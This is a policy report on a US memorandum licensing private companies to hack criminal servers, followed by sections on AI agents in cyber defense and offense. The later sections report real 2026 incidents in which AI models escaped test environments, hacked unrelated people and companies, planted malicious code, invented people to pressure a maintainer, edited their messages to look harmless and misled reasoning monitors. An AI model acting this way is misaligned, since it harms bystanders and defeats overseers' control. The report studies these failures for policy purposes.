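Suppose a security company in the program also works for the hospital. After the ransomware attack, the hospital gives the company its traffic logs, which show the server in Rotterdam. The memorandum permits commercial agreements to share such information, as long as the client collected it in its normal business. Federal, state and local agencies can make similar agreements, so a city could point the company to whoever is attacking its water system.

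The company then prepares a proposal, called an operations package, using the center's standard templates. It has to choose between two kinds of operation. In a "cyber surveillance operation", it would secretly enter the server without the owner's permission and copy the gang's files, and it could briefly disrupt something if necessary to get in. In a "cyber effects operation", it could stop the attacking program or wipe the disks.

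The next step is deconfliction, which means checking that the operation won't disrupt someone else's operation. The package goes through a process involving federal law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, the Treasury, Defense and Justice. One of them may already have access to the server, as the FBI had to Hive's network. Officials must also decide whether the gang is a permitted target and whether the operation would damage other American interests. A classified annex governs much of this stage.

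Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, decide whether to approve a package. They must coordinate, review the package, and give the company written approval and direction. The text is unclear about whether both have to agree. Under one clause, each director can approve operations by "personnel of their respective departments" after coordinating with the other, which suggests only a duty to consult. Under another, "the Program Executive Directors" approve every package, which suggests that both must approve. The operating procedures would have to settle this, because the public text includes no way to resolve a disagreement.

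The company may act only after that, under a contract with one of the two departments. Afterward it reports what it did and what it learned about the gang.

### The safeguards

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The directors may not approve operations with "Critical Outcomes": likely death, serious injury, or a use of force or armed attack under international law | Killing someone, or starting a conflict with another state | Planners may not know what else depends on the machine |
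| A company that exceeds its approved limits, for example by hitting an American's computer, must stop, limit what it keeps and notify the center | Hacking Americans by mistake | The company has to notice |
| The Justice Department reviews activity that is aimed at Americans or raises other legal obligations | Skipping a court order or other permission the law requires | The same department helps run the program |
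| Contracts may require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million | Companies that ignore their contracts | It is optional, and a small sum for a large contractor |
| The center evaluates each company at least once a year | Companies that have become careless or less capable | A company could run many operations between evaluations |

The program sets a fairly high limit on effects. A company may destroy data, and perhaps equipment, if the operation does not amount to a use of force and is unlikely to seriously hurt anyone. By one description, the military's delegation under NSPM-13 also excludes "significant economic effects", but the August memorandum does not. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) note in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that it is unclear whether anyone may approve an operation above the limit or whether such operations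 are prohibited.

A company must notify the center if it comes to believe that an approved operation "may" have a Critical Outcome, a lower threshold than the "likely" that bars approval. The lower threshold is sensible, since even a modest chance of stopping a ventilator is worth reporting. Oddly, the text requires only notification in this case, and the express duty to stop applies to operations that go beyond their approved limits.

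If the package wrongly identified the Rotterdam dentist's hijacked computer as the gang's and the directors approved the package, the company could wipe the machine without exceeding its limits. The listed examples of going too far all involve Americans or computers in the United States. The public text doesn't require anyone to tell the dentist or the Dutch government, and it doesn't direct a forfeited bond to people the company has harmed. The published safeguards mostly protect Americans, though the secret annex or the procedures may deal with foreign bystanders.

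Jason Kikta of the software company Automox, a panelist in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), observed that the safeguards address only inadvertent targeting of Americans. The memorandum does not forbid intentional targeting, but it requires any legally required authorization, from a judge or otherwise, before the directors approve the operation.

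### Which way does the presumption push mistakes?

The program's exclusion of foreign government hackers covers only groups that are an institutional part of a government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. News reports often describe the exclusion more broadly, as covering hackers directed by a foreign government.

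Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026) describes two cases that show why the word "wholly" matters. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and protecting criminals who broke into Yahoo. One of the criminals also hacked for his own profit. The Treasury says that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the gang Evil Corp, worked for the FSB while his gang robbed people. A gang like this could remain a permitted target even if everyone agreed that it did some work for the Russian state.

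Officials can mistakenly spare an ordinary gang because it looks like part of a state, or let a company attack a state's own hackers because they look like criminals. The presumption makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely. The risk of the second is greatest with the state units that hide best, because clear intelligence about them is missing.

There is a reasonable case for accepting this, because if officials had to prove that a gang was independent, Moscow could protect any criminal it liked by keeping the relationship unclear. Michael Daniel, the former Obama official, told Defense One that the wording could "call the Russians' bluff", because the Kremlin would have to acknowledge a gang or let it take the damage. But he also said the United States would need to choose targets carefully, and that accidentally hitting Russian intelligence personnel could have much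 greater consequences. The company might well suffer the retaliation for such a mistake, even though an official in Washington had made it.

The intelligence agencies are the main protection against such mistakes, because they take part in deconfliction and may recognize a target the company has misread. Kikta called the idea that companies could attribute attacks better than the NSA "just farcical". He is probably right about state hackers, though a company that has spent months cleaning up after one gang may know that gang very well. Justin Sherman, who runs a research firm in Washington, told Defense One that agencies can share only some of what they know with companies, and that anyone working from incomplete information will sometimes be wrong.

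The presumption covers only a group's ties to a government. The public text sets no standard of proof for whether the group committed the crime or whether a particular server belongs to it, and it does not define "cyber-enabled crime". Baker McKenzie's *United States president authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) lists economic espionage as an example of such crime, an offense that governments often commit. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, could not rule out the program being used to spy on foreign groups trying to influence American politics, though he hoped existing law would forbid it.

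### Can case-by-case approval keep pace?

The president has delegated the power to approve operations only to the two directors. They have standing authority over a class of targets, with a limit on effects, a duty to report each year, and no expiry date. Companies have no standing authority, so they need a new written approval each time they want to enter a criminal's computer. Without one, a company may still collect information from its clients, propose operations at any time, and use whatever rights it already had to defend networks lawfully.

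That makes the companies less free than Cyber Command, which can carry out several activities under one approved plan. The program would also be of little use to the hospital at two in the morning, because even if the company had the package ready within the hour, half a dozen departments and agencies might have to look at it. The program seems better suited to slow work, such as mapping a gang's servers for weeks and then disabling them all on the same day.

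The program could well be faster than the current practice of preparing a court case for each disruption, but nobody has yet shown how long deconfliction takes. Daniel said he knew of no precedent for coordinating government decisions and company operations in anything close to real time.

Nick Leiserson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks the program's design can let companies act quickly or keep them from interfering with government operations, but not both. Companies with more freedom would act sooner but would be more likely to spoil a federal case just before an indictment. Checking with every agency would prevent this but take up the time that the freedom was meant to save. Cooper and Chertoff similarly note that Trump abandoned Obama's coordination process in 2018 to give military commanders more freedom, and is now having one built for companies.

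The number of operations matters as much as the speed of each one. If companies proposed operations as often as Cyber Command carries out missions, about 22 a day, each director would have to review a package every 22 minutes, working eight hours a day, seven days a week. The comparison is rough, but requiring both directors to review every package personally will either limit the program to a modest number of operations or lead to hurried reviews.

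One way the program could go faster without breaking its own rules is for the directors to approve larger packages. The public text doesn't limit how much one package may cover, so a package might let a company disable any server that a named gang rents over the next thirty days. The company would have written approval but would decide for itself whether each new server belonged to the gang, which would give it standing authority on a small scale.

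The center could also automate part of the work. The memorandum directs it to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", consistent with the law and the memorandum's other requirements. The word "shall" in the clause makes this an obligation, but "wherever appropriate" leaves the center a lot of discretion. Software could at least check whether a package is complete and whether its addresses appear on another agency's list, which would save time and might catch conflicts that tired people miss.

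A more ambitious system could score each package against the standard criteria and recommend approval. Under the memorandum, the directors would still have to review and sign each package, so the software could not make the decision. But a director who receives fifty recommendations a day and has rarely seen a bad one will tend to sign the next. How often the directors reject or change a package that the software has recommended, and how long they spend on each one, would help show whether they still exercise judgment.

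### Who is liable when something goes wrong?

The companies' legal protection depends on the government's control. The memorandum makes every operation the government's own, which is meant to bring the companies under the exemption that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has squarely decided whether the exemption covers a private company doing an agency's work. The president can't settle the question by memorandum because, as Bailey emphasized, a memorandum can't override a statute.

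Protection from lawsuits is also uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) warns that the program does not protect companies from civil claims for collateral damage, and that if criminal cases follow, courts might force a company to reveal its tools and personnel. In a recent case involving the military contractor Fluor, the Supreme Court ruled that contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. The best protection is therefore a very detailed order. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) had already advised companies in March to get explicit instructions for every aspect of an operation.

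This advice conflicts with the program's purpose, because the administration wants companies for their ingenuity but they are legally safest when they only follow directions. Under the advice, an operator who finds a second server during an operation should stop and ask, even if they could disable it in a minute. The problem is worse for a company that uses AI agents. Cooper and Chertoff warn that if an agent bypasses its limits or human oversight, it would be acting outside government supervision, and the company could face significant liability for what the agent did.

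Some companies may lose rights they have now. Network and cloud providers have certain legal powers to protect their own systems. Bailey explained that they lose some of those powers when they act as a proxy for the government, because Congress did not intend the powers to be a way around the constitutional limits on government searches.

Nobody has publicly explained who pays if a company follows an approved plan that was based on wrong intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security didn't answer when Defense One asked. It seems fair for the government to pay, since it chose the target and required the company to obey. A contract could include a promise to do so, and a company would be wise to insist on it, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

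### Employees abroad

The operator who enters the Rotterdam server could still be prosecuted under Dutch law, because the US government's protection does not apply in foreign courts. Bailey said the companies are taking on a lot of risk without much protection.

Acting for a government is not a reliable defense against criminal charges. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for Chinese government agencies. The United States would find it hard to object in principle if another country charged an American contractor for similar work, though it could reply that i-Soon's targets included dissidents and news organizations rather than criminals.

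Government hackers run some of the same risks, but they don't usually have offices abroad. Jen Ellis, a cybersecurity policy specialist on the institute's panel, thought that large multinationals might stay out of the operations and subcontract them to companies without foreign business. She couldn't tell from the memorandum whether this would be allowed. Subcontracting would reduce the legal exposure, but the work would go to firms with fewer lawyers and less to lose. Christopher Painter warned of retaliation, saying companies could "paint the target on themselves" if their role became public.

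### Whose attackers come first?

A hospital can pay a company in the program for protection, and the government may pay the same company to attack the hospital's attackers. If a bank pays the company more than the hospital does, the company has a reason to propose operations against the bank's attackers first. The directors can reject weak proposals, but they can't approve an operation against the hospital's attackers unless someone proposes it.

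The program requires companies to tell the center about their commercial agreements, so an official can at least see when a proposed target is a client's main problem. The agreements with state and local agencies could also help victims who have little money. Neither measure prevents the bias toward paying clients, and the center could do more by drawing up its own list of the most harmful gangs and asking companies for packages against those.

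The memorandum doesn't specify how companies will be paid, but federal agencies generally can't accept free services, so contracts will have to set a price. Paying for each completed operation would encourage companies to propose many easy ones. Leiserson said that the government might reasonably spend large sums to move faster, but that the administration had not yet shown a budget for it.

### Responsibility between states

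In the United States, the companies need every operation to be a government operation. That status also makes the United States responsible abroad for what they do, because the memorandum has them act "exclusively" on the government's behalf and under its supervision. If the Netherlands learned who had wiped the dentist's computer, the United States could hardly claim that the company had acted on its own.

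This is an advantage over unlicensed hack-back, because there is a government to complain to. But federal approval doesn't make an operation lawful in the Netherlands. The memorandum requires the program to respect American international obligations but doesn't mention the host country's consent. On the Dutch view of sovereignty, the United States would need either that consent or a plea of necessity. A slow approval process makes necessity harder to argue, because an operation that has waited three weeks for approval rarely looks like the only way to prevent imminent harm.

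Aspen Digital doubts that the government will actually supervise the companies, writing, "Approval is paperwork. Supervision is capability." It also objects that Trump has done by directive what Congress has declined to do through the bills on letters of marque. Comparing the companies to privateers overstates what the directive's text allows, because they need approval for each operation and no clause entitles them to a share of what they seize. The comparison would be more convincing if officials signed packages they couldn't evaluate and then had no way to watch the operation. A government employee who can see the operator's screen and stop the work would be a much better safeguard than a signature.

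### What has happened since August?

Every operation must comply with operating procedures that the directors had to establish by October 11. There is no public confirmation that they met that deadline. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported four days later that the administration was still moving to fill the program's leadership and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies, which makes it doubtful that the procedures were ready on time. They may exist by now without the public knowing, since they have to follow the classified annex.

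Companies have reasons to wait. In August, CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* criticized the memorandum for lacking details that would "make or break" the effort. In October, Bailey (2026) predicted in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives at companies able to act at scale were unlikely to accept such poorly defined risks. Cooper and Chertoff expect that traditional defense and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialize in offensive hacking are more likely to participate.

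The program's first status report is due to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director by February 8, 2027. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to Congress. On November 23, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would temporarily run the cyber director's office while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation. If Clayton is still running the office in February, one of the report's two recipients will also lead the intelligence agencies that help vet the program's targets.

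### Military contractors

Separately, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would let contractors carry out part of the Pentagon's own cyber operations, starting with access development (finding and opening a way into a network). At present, only uniformed personnel may do the "hands-on-keyboard" work of breaking into an adversary's systems, even when they use tools that contractors built, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard* (2026).

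Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) describes the provision as a pilot program to test whether contractor cyber operations are feasible. Supporters hope it would help the United States compete with China's much larger supply of hackers, so unlike the August program, it could involve contractors in operations against a foreign state.

La Rue (2022) argued in *Outsourcing the Cyber Kill Chain* that contractors should support every phase of Cyber Command's operations, but only in short operations in the "gray zone" between peace and war. Starting with access development is cautious because a service member could still decide whether to damage anything. But the network's owner can't tell that a contractor has permission only to gain access, and a Chinese official who finds the intruder may assume it plans to do damage.

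The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 on June 12, according to MeriTalk, eight days after its House counterpart approved a different version 44 to 12. Both chambers must pass their bills and then agree on a single text. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December, and it was unclear whether the contractor provision would survive. If the provision survives, it could ease the shortage of operators that Sutton described in September.

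## How much do AI agents already do in cyber defense and attack?

AI agents already carry out most of the steps in some real intrusions, and the US Army is training them to do analysts' jobs on its own network. The Army also wants agents that can disable targets on enemy networks with little supervision, though it has not said publicly that it has used any. Agents can do much of this work far faster than people. But in 2026 several of the most capable models attacked people and companies unrelated to their assigned task, and they often continued despite evidence that the targets were real.

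### Two early designs

In August 2014 Edward Snowden told Wired that the NSA was developing MonsterMind, a defense system that would neutralize foreign cyberattacks instantly, without human involvement, and could also strike back (Zetter, 2014). He objected that attackers can fake the origin of an attack. For example, someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the system might then retaliate against a Russian hospital. No public evidence shows that the NSA ever used MonsterMind.

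A human operator can make the same mistake, but may also stop to ask who owns the server. An automatic system would repeat the mistake whenever an attack looked the same. Anyone who worked out its rules could direct it at a third party, as in Kerr's "bankshot" attack, and nobody would be on duty to notice.

In 2018, a NATO research group published a design for an autonomous cyber-defense agent, which some of the group's members developed further in a 2023 book. The group had in mind a military vehicle or drone that is infected with malware after losing contact with headquarters, so that no specialist can help. The agent would work out what was happening on the machine, plan a response, carry it out and learn from the result, coordinating with other agents where possible.

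The response might include deleting or quarantining software, which could itself disable the vehicle. The 2018 design allowed such destructive steps only on the computer where the agent was running and only under rules of engagement. An agent that followed those rules could ruin its own side's equipment by mistake, but it couldn't damage a third party's server.

### Agents on the Army's network

Army Cyber Command, the Army's headquarters for cyber operations, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents. It began with about a dozen people and a few roles, such as data engineer. By October it had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, modeled on the human teams that defend military networks, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents practice in a sandbox, a test environment separate from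 the real network. People check their work, retrain them, and have gradually let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon network.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, says in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person supervises what the AI agents do. A governance board within the command decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* reported in August that human commanders decide which operational risks the machines may handle. Eubank wants to reduce the guardrails gradually as the agents improve, and says that none has strayed so far.

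Starting with close supervision and relaxing it task by task is sensible, but it depends on how much the supervisors can see. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months, and that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. If that speed were typical, each check would cover about three months of one analyst's work. Nobody could review that much in detail, so the supervisors would have to rely on samples or on summaries, which the agents might have written.

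The Army is also buying defensive agents from industry. More than 100 companies applied to its Project Griffin, which aims to build a system of agents to defend Army networks. By October, the Army had cut the list to two companies.

Cyber Command, which directs the wider military effort, requested $5 million for an "AI for Cyber Operations" program in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). These requests show what the command wants more than what it has built. A command official told Matishak that AI projects were everywhere and that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". If so, the command may not have a complete list of its own agents, which it would need to suspend their authority in a crisis.

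### ECHOTRIBBLE

The Army's plan for offensive agents is called ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle (2026) obtained the Army's documents for possible contractors and describes them in the Intercept article *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. In them, the Army asks for agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and able to neutralize targets, which can mean disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them. In the Army's example, the software arrives on one laptop, finds the other devices on the network and makes a copy of itself for each.

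*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Army received 65 proposals and picked one on October 8 without naming the bidder. The Army's slides had planned a prototype for about November 23, six months after the start of work. There was still no contract in October, so the prototype is probably late.

According to the public description, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's report, adds that the Army could program "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack. To stay hidden, the agents would report back as little as possible.

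The triggers would work like a delegation's list of permitted targets. The stealth is harder to reconcile with how Eubank supervises his defensive agents, because nobody can check daily on software that avoids contact. Commanders might also be unable to recall it if a ceasefire began or they discovered they had chosen the wrong target.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept that he worried more about the systems an agent would pass through than about its target. An agent chasing an adversary might also disable an American water utility that the adversary had broken into. The example is realistic, since Chinese groups have used hijacked American routers to reach their victims. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, called a mandate to neutralize threats "incredibly dangerous" given how current AI systems fail. His opposition isn't surprising, since he founded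 a group that wants a moratorium on AI development, but the incidents of 2026 give his view a good deal of support.

### Which rules apply to these agents?

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover cyber agents. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the January 2023 version exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", as the 2012 original did in similar words. Unless a later revision has removed the exemption, the Army could put ECHOTRIBBLE into use without that review.

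Even with the exemption, an agent's operation abroad needs authority from the president or the secretary of defense, and Congress must still receive notice. In a war, the law of armed conflict applies whether a soldier or a program selects the target. But lawmakers wrote the notice rules with human operators in mind. If an agent copies itself onto forty devices in three countries, that could count as one operation or forty, and Congress would learn much less from the 48-hour notice if the Pentagon counted only one.

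In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted general principles for AI. One is that the military should be able to detect unintended behavior in its AI systems and switch them off, which would be difficult with an agent that hardly communicates. Applying the principles also requires staff, and Bot Mutiny notes that the Pentagon's AI office told government auditors it had filled only three of the ten positions on its responsible AI team.

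Private companies have less freedom. The law against hacking and the August 2026 memorandum's requirement for written approval apply to them whether an employee or an AI agent does the work.

### Models with fewer restrictions

AI companies train their most capable models to refuse dangerous hacking requests and add separate filters, called classifiers, that block such requests. These safeguards also obstruct defenders, who need to look for the same weaknesses as attackers, so the companies have begun to offer less restricted models to customers they have vetted.

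Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for defensive security work. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 ships without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. When Anthropic launched the program in April 2026 with an earlier Mythos model, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software.

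OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, started in February 2026 and is open to more people. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. OpenAI still forbids these users from stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without permission. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, for customers who had passed further checks.

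Neither program gives anyone a legal right to enter an attacker's machine. A hospital's security firm could lawfully use such a model to find weak points in the hospital's network, but not to break into the server in Rotterdam.

Vetting customers can keep out criminals, but it does not check what a model will do once a trustworthy customer leaves it running. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents in which its own models attacked real systems during tests. A defender who receives Mythos 5 without those classifiers therefore needs good monitoring to replace them.

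### How fast are AI-run attacks?

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and, at its peak, made thousands of requests, often several per second. People stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per operation, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in.

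Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Claude has improved a great deal since then, so an attacker today would probably need to check less.

In another campaign, AI helped attackers with modest skills reach more victims. Amazon reported in February 2026 that a Russian-speaking group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The group mostly exploited weak passwords and moved on to easier targets when it met better defenses, so basic precautions still worked.

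The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests how much they can do without help by having them attack simulated company networks. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete one of these simulations, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had completed it in six of ten attempts. The model also completed a harder simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. The networks had no live defenders, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack, but stronger models have come out since May.

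Defenders have to respond quickly when an intruder starts moving from one machine to the rest of the network. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals took an average of 48 minutes to do this in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. These figures cover criminals in general, including many who use little AI. Even so, a team that takes an hour to assemble will often be too late, and only an automatic response could help against the fastest intrusions.

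Automatic responses are already common on defenders' own networks. Microsoft, for example, sells software that can disconnect an infected computer or suspend a stolen account without waiting for an administrator. AI also helps defenders repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

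The same figures are a weaker argument for letting an agent strike the attacker's server. Once software has disconnected the hospital's infected machines from that server, the hospital gains little from disabling the server a few seconds later, though other victims might benefit. AI attacks can also be fairly slow overall. The seven test runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given someone watching plenty of time to step in.

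### When agents attacked the wrong targets

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, each of which had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

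The unsanctioned actions took place between July 25 and July 28. The security team shut everything down within an hour of receiving an alert about unusual traffic. But the people involved learned of the problem late because they had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate is high, but the test conditions encouraged the behavior. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers, and nobody had explicitly told the model to leave outsiders alone. Errors in some task instructions also led it to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But it also went out of bounds in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

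Several other tests that came to light in 2026 went wrong in different ways:

| Model | How it reached real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | Found a way out of the test environment | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and accounts on four other services |
| Mythos 5 | Testers connected it to the internet by mistake | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
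| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same mistake | Copied user data from a real company in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal Anthropic research model | The same mistake | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same mistake | Broke into other organizations' systems after it could not abort its task |

TechSpot reported the number of other services affected in the OpenAI case. The other four cases come from Anthropic's assessment, which followed a search of roughly 481 million records of its models' work. The search found no other cases as severe.

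In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Center, objects to treating these cases as the same. OpenAI's models escaped, Anthropic connected its models to the internet by accident, and UK AISI did so on purpose. He says their common feature was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

The Opus 4.7 case is especially relevant to cyber defense because the model made a mistake about authorization. During an exercise involving a fictional company, it found a real company with a similar name. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was an allowed target because the names matched and the company's systems were reachable from the exercise. It almost never questioned this assumption. A defensive agent could easily make a similar mistake if a criminal group and a dental practice rented servers from the same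 company.

When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. In the original exercise, the internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. It kept attacking in most reruns, so Anthropic suspects that the original outcome was lucky.

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody tells them to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable when someone uses Claude to write a report. But an agent with permission to disable attackers' servers would be doing work much closer to these tests than to ordinary use.

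### Telling the model that the target is real

During the July incident, Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it believed this, better information might have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI study (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this by replaying the incident with simulated tools that could not affect anyone.

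Long-running agents regularly condense their earlier work into a summary to reduce the text they must process. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm anyone and whether it was within the rules.

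After about four pieces of information were added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions.

The model attacked far less often, in 3 of 25 runs, when the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack. That is still about one run in eight, and a commander would be unlikely to keep an officer who disobeyed direct orders not to attack that often. The researchers put the ban in the summary, and it might work even better in the main instructions, where operators normally put such limits.

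Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. If so, it might be less careful when it doesn't suspect a test.

Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files.

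This kind of reasoning can mislead supervisors too. In Anthropic's incident with the malicious software, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior.

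An important limitation of the replay is that the models really were in a simulation. A model that noticed this could attack without endangering anyone, so its behavior might not carry over to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replay because it recognized the simulation too often. This limitation makes the exact rates uncertain, but it can't explain away the original incident, in which Mythos 5 targeted real people.

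Newer models seem to do better. In Anthropic's recreation of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30 percent would be far too high for an agent with access to other people's servers, though Anthropic designed the exercise so that the only solution was out of bounds.

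### AI models in crisis games

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published 21 simulated crises in which the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the political leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the games, and no model chose to surrender. These games differ too much from Schneider's wargame for a direct comparison, but the human teams in hers used nuclear weapons much less often, at most 21 percent of the time in any group.

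In 2024, Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving 214 national security experts and simulated teams of language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices.

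In both studies, older models played a national leader with the full range of military and diplomatic options. A cyber agent would have a much narrower job. A more useful game for testing such agents would give them a list of permitted targets and a limit on the effects they may cause, with the quickest solution breaking one of these restrictions. Researchers would then count how often the agents stopped to ask a person.

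## What would standing authority for a defensive AI agent have to specify?

An order giving a defensive AI agent standing authority would need the same parts as an order to a military commander, including which targets it may act against and who is liable for its mistakes. It would have to be more exact, because a commander uses judgment where an order is unclear, while some of the agents tested in 2026 used bad arguments to justify continuing. On present evidence, such an order is defensible for actions on the owner's own network and for requests to hosting companies, but hard to defend for breaking into other people's computers. A possible exception is a government agent that briefly interrupts servers that people have already checked, in a country that has agreed to it. No such order is public, so any suggested clause is a proposal rather than a description of practice.

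### The case for acting without asking

An attacker's AI agent can act without waiting for permission. Suppose the gang attacking the hospital has an agent that sets up a new server every minute, while the defenders need ten minutes to approve action against each one. After an hour, the gang has added sixty servers and the defenders have disabled six. Ten times as many reviewers would only let the defenders keep pace, and the gang could then speed up at almost no cost.

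Military researchers were making a similar argument before language models could hack. In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, Théron and Kott (2019) expected the speed, scale and complexity of attacks to overwhelm the people defending military networks. They also insisted on weighing any drawback of a defensive agent against the death or destruction an enemy could cause without it. That demand is fair, because a supervisor's caution can also do harm, for example if ransomware closes an emergency room while the supervisor is still reading the agent's summary.

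Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, extend the argument beyond the defender's own network in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*. They think that if AI agents can devise new attacks in minutes or seconds, defenders may have to become more aggressive, for example by finding and compromising the attackers' infrastructure. The Trump administration's March 2026 strategy also goes beyond defending networks, promising to adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption" (quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*).

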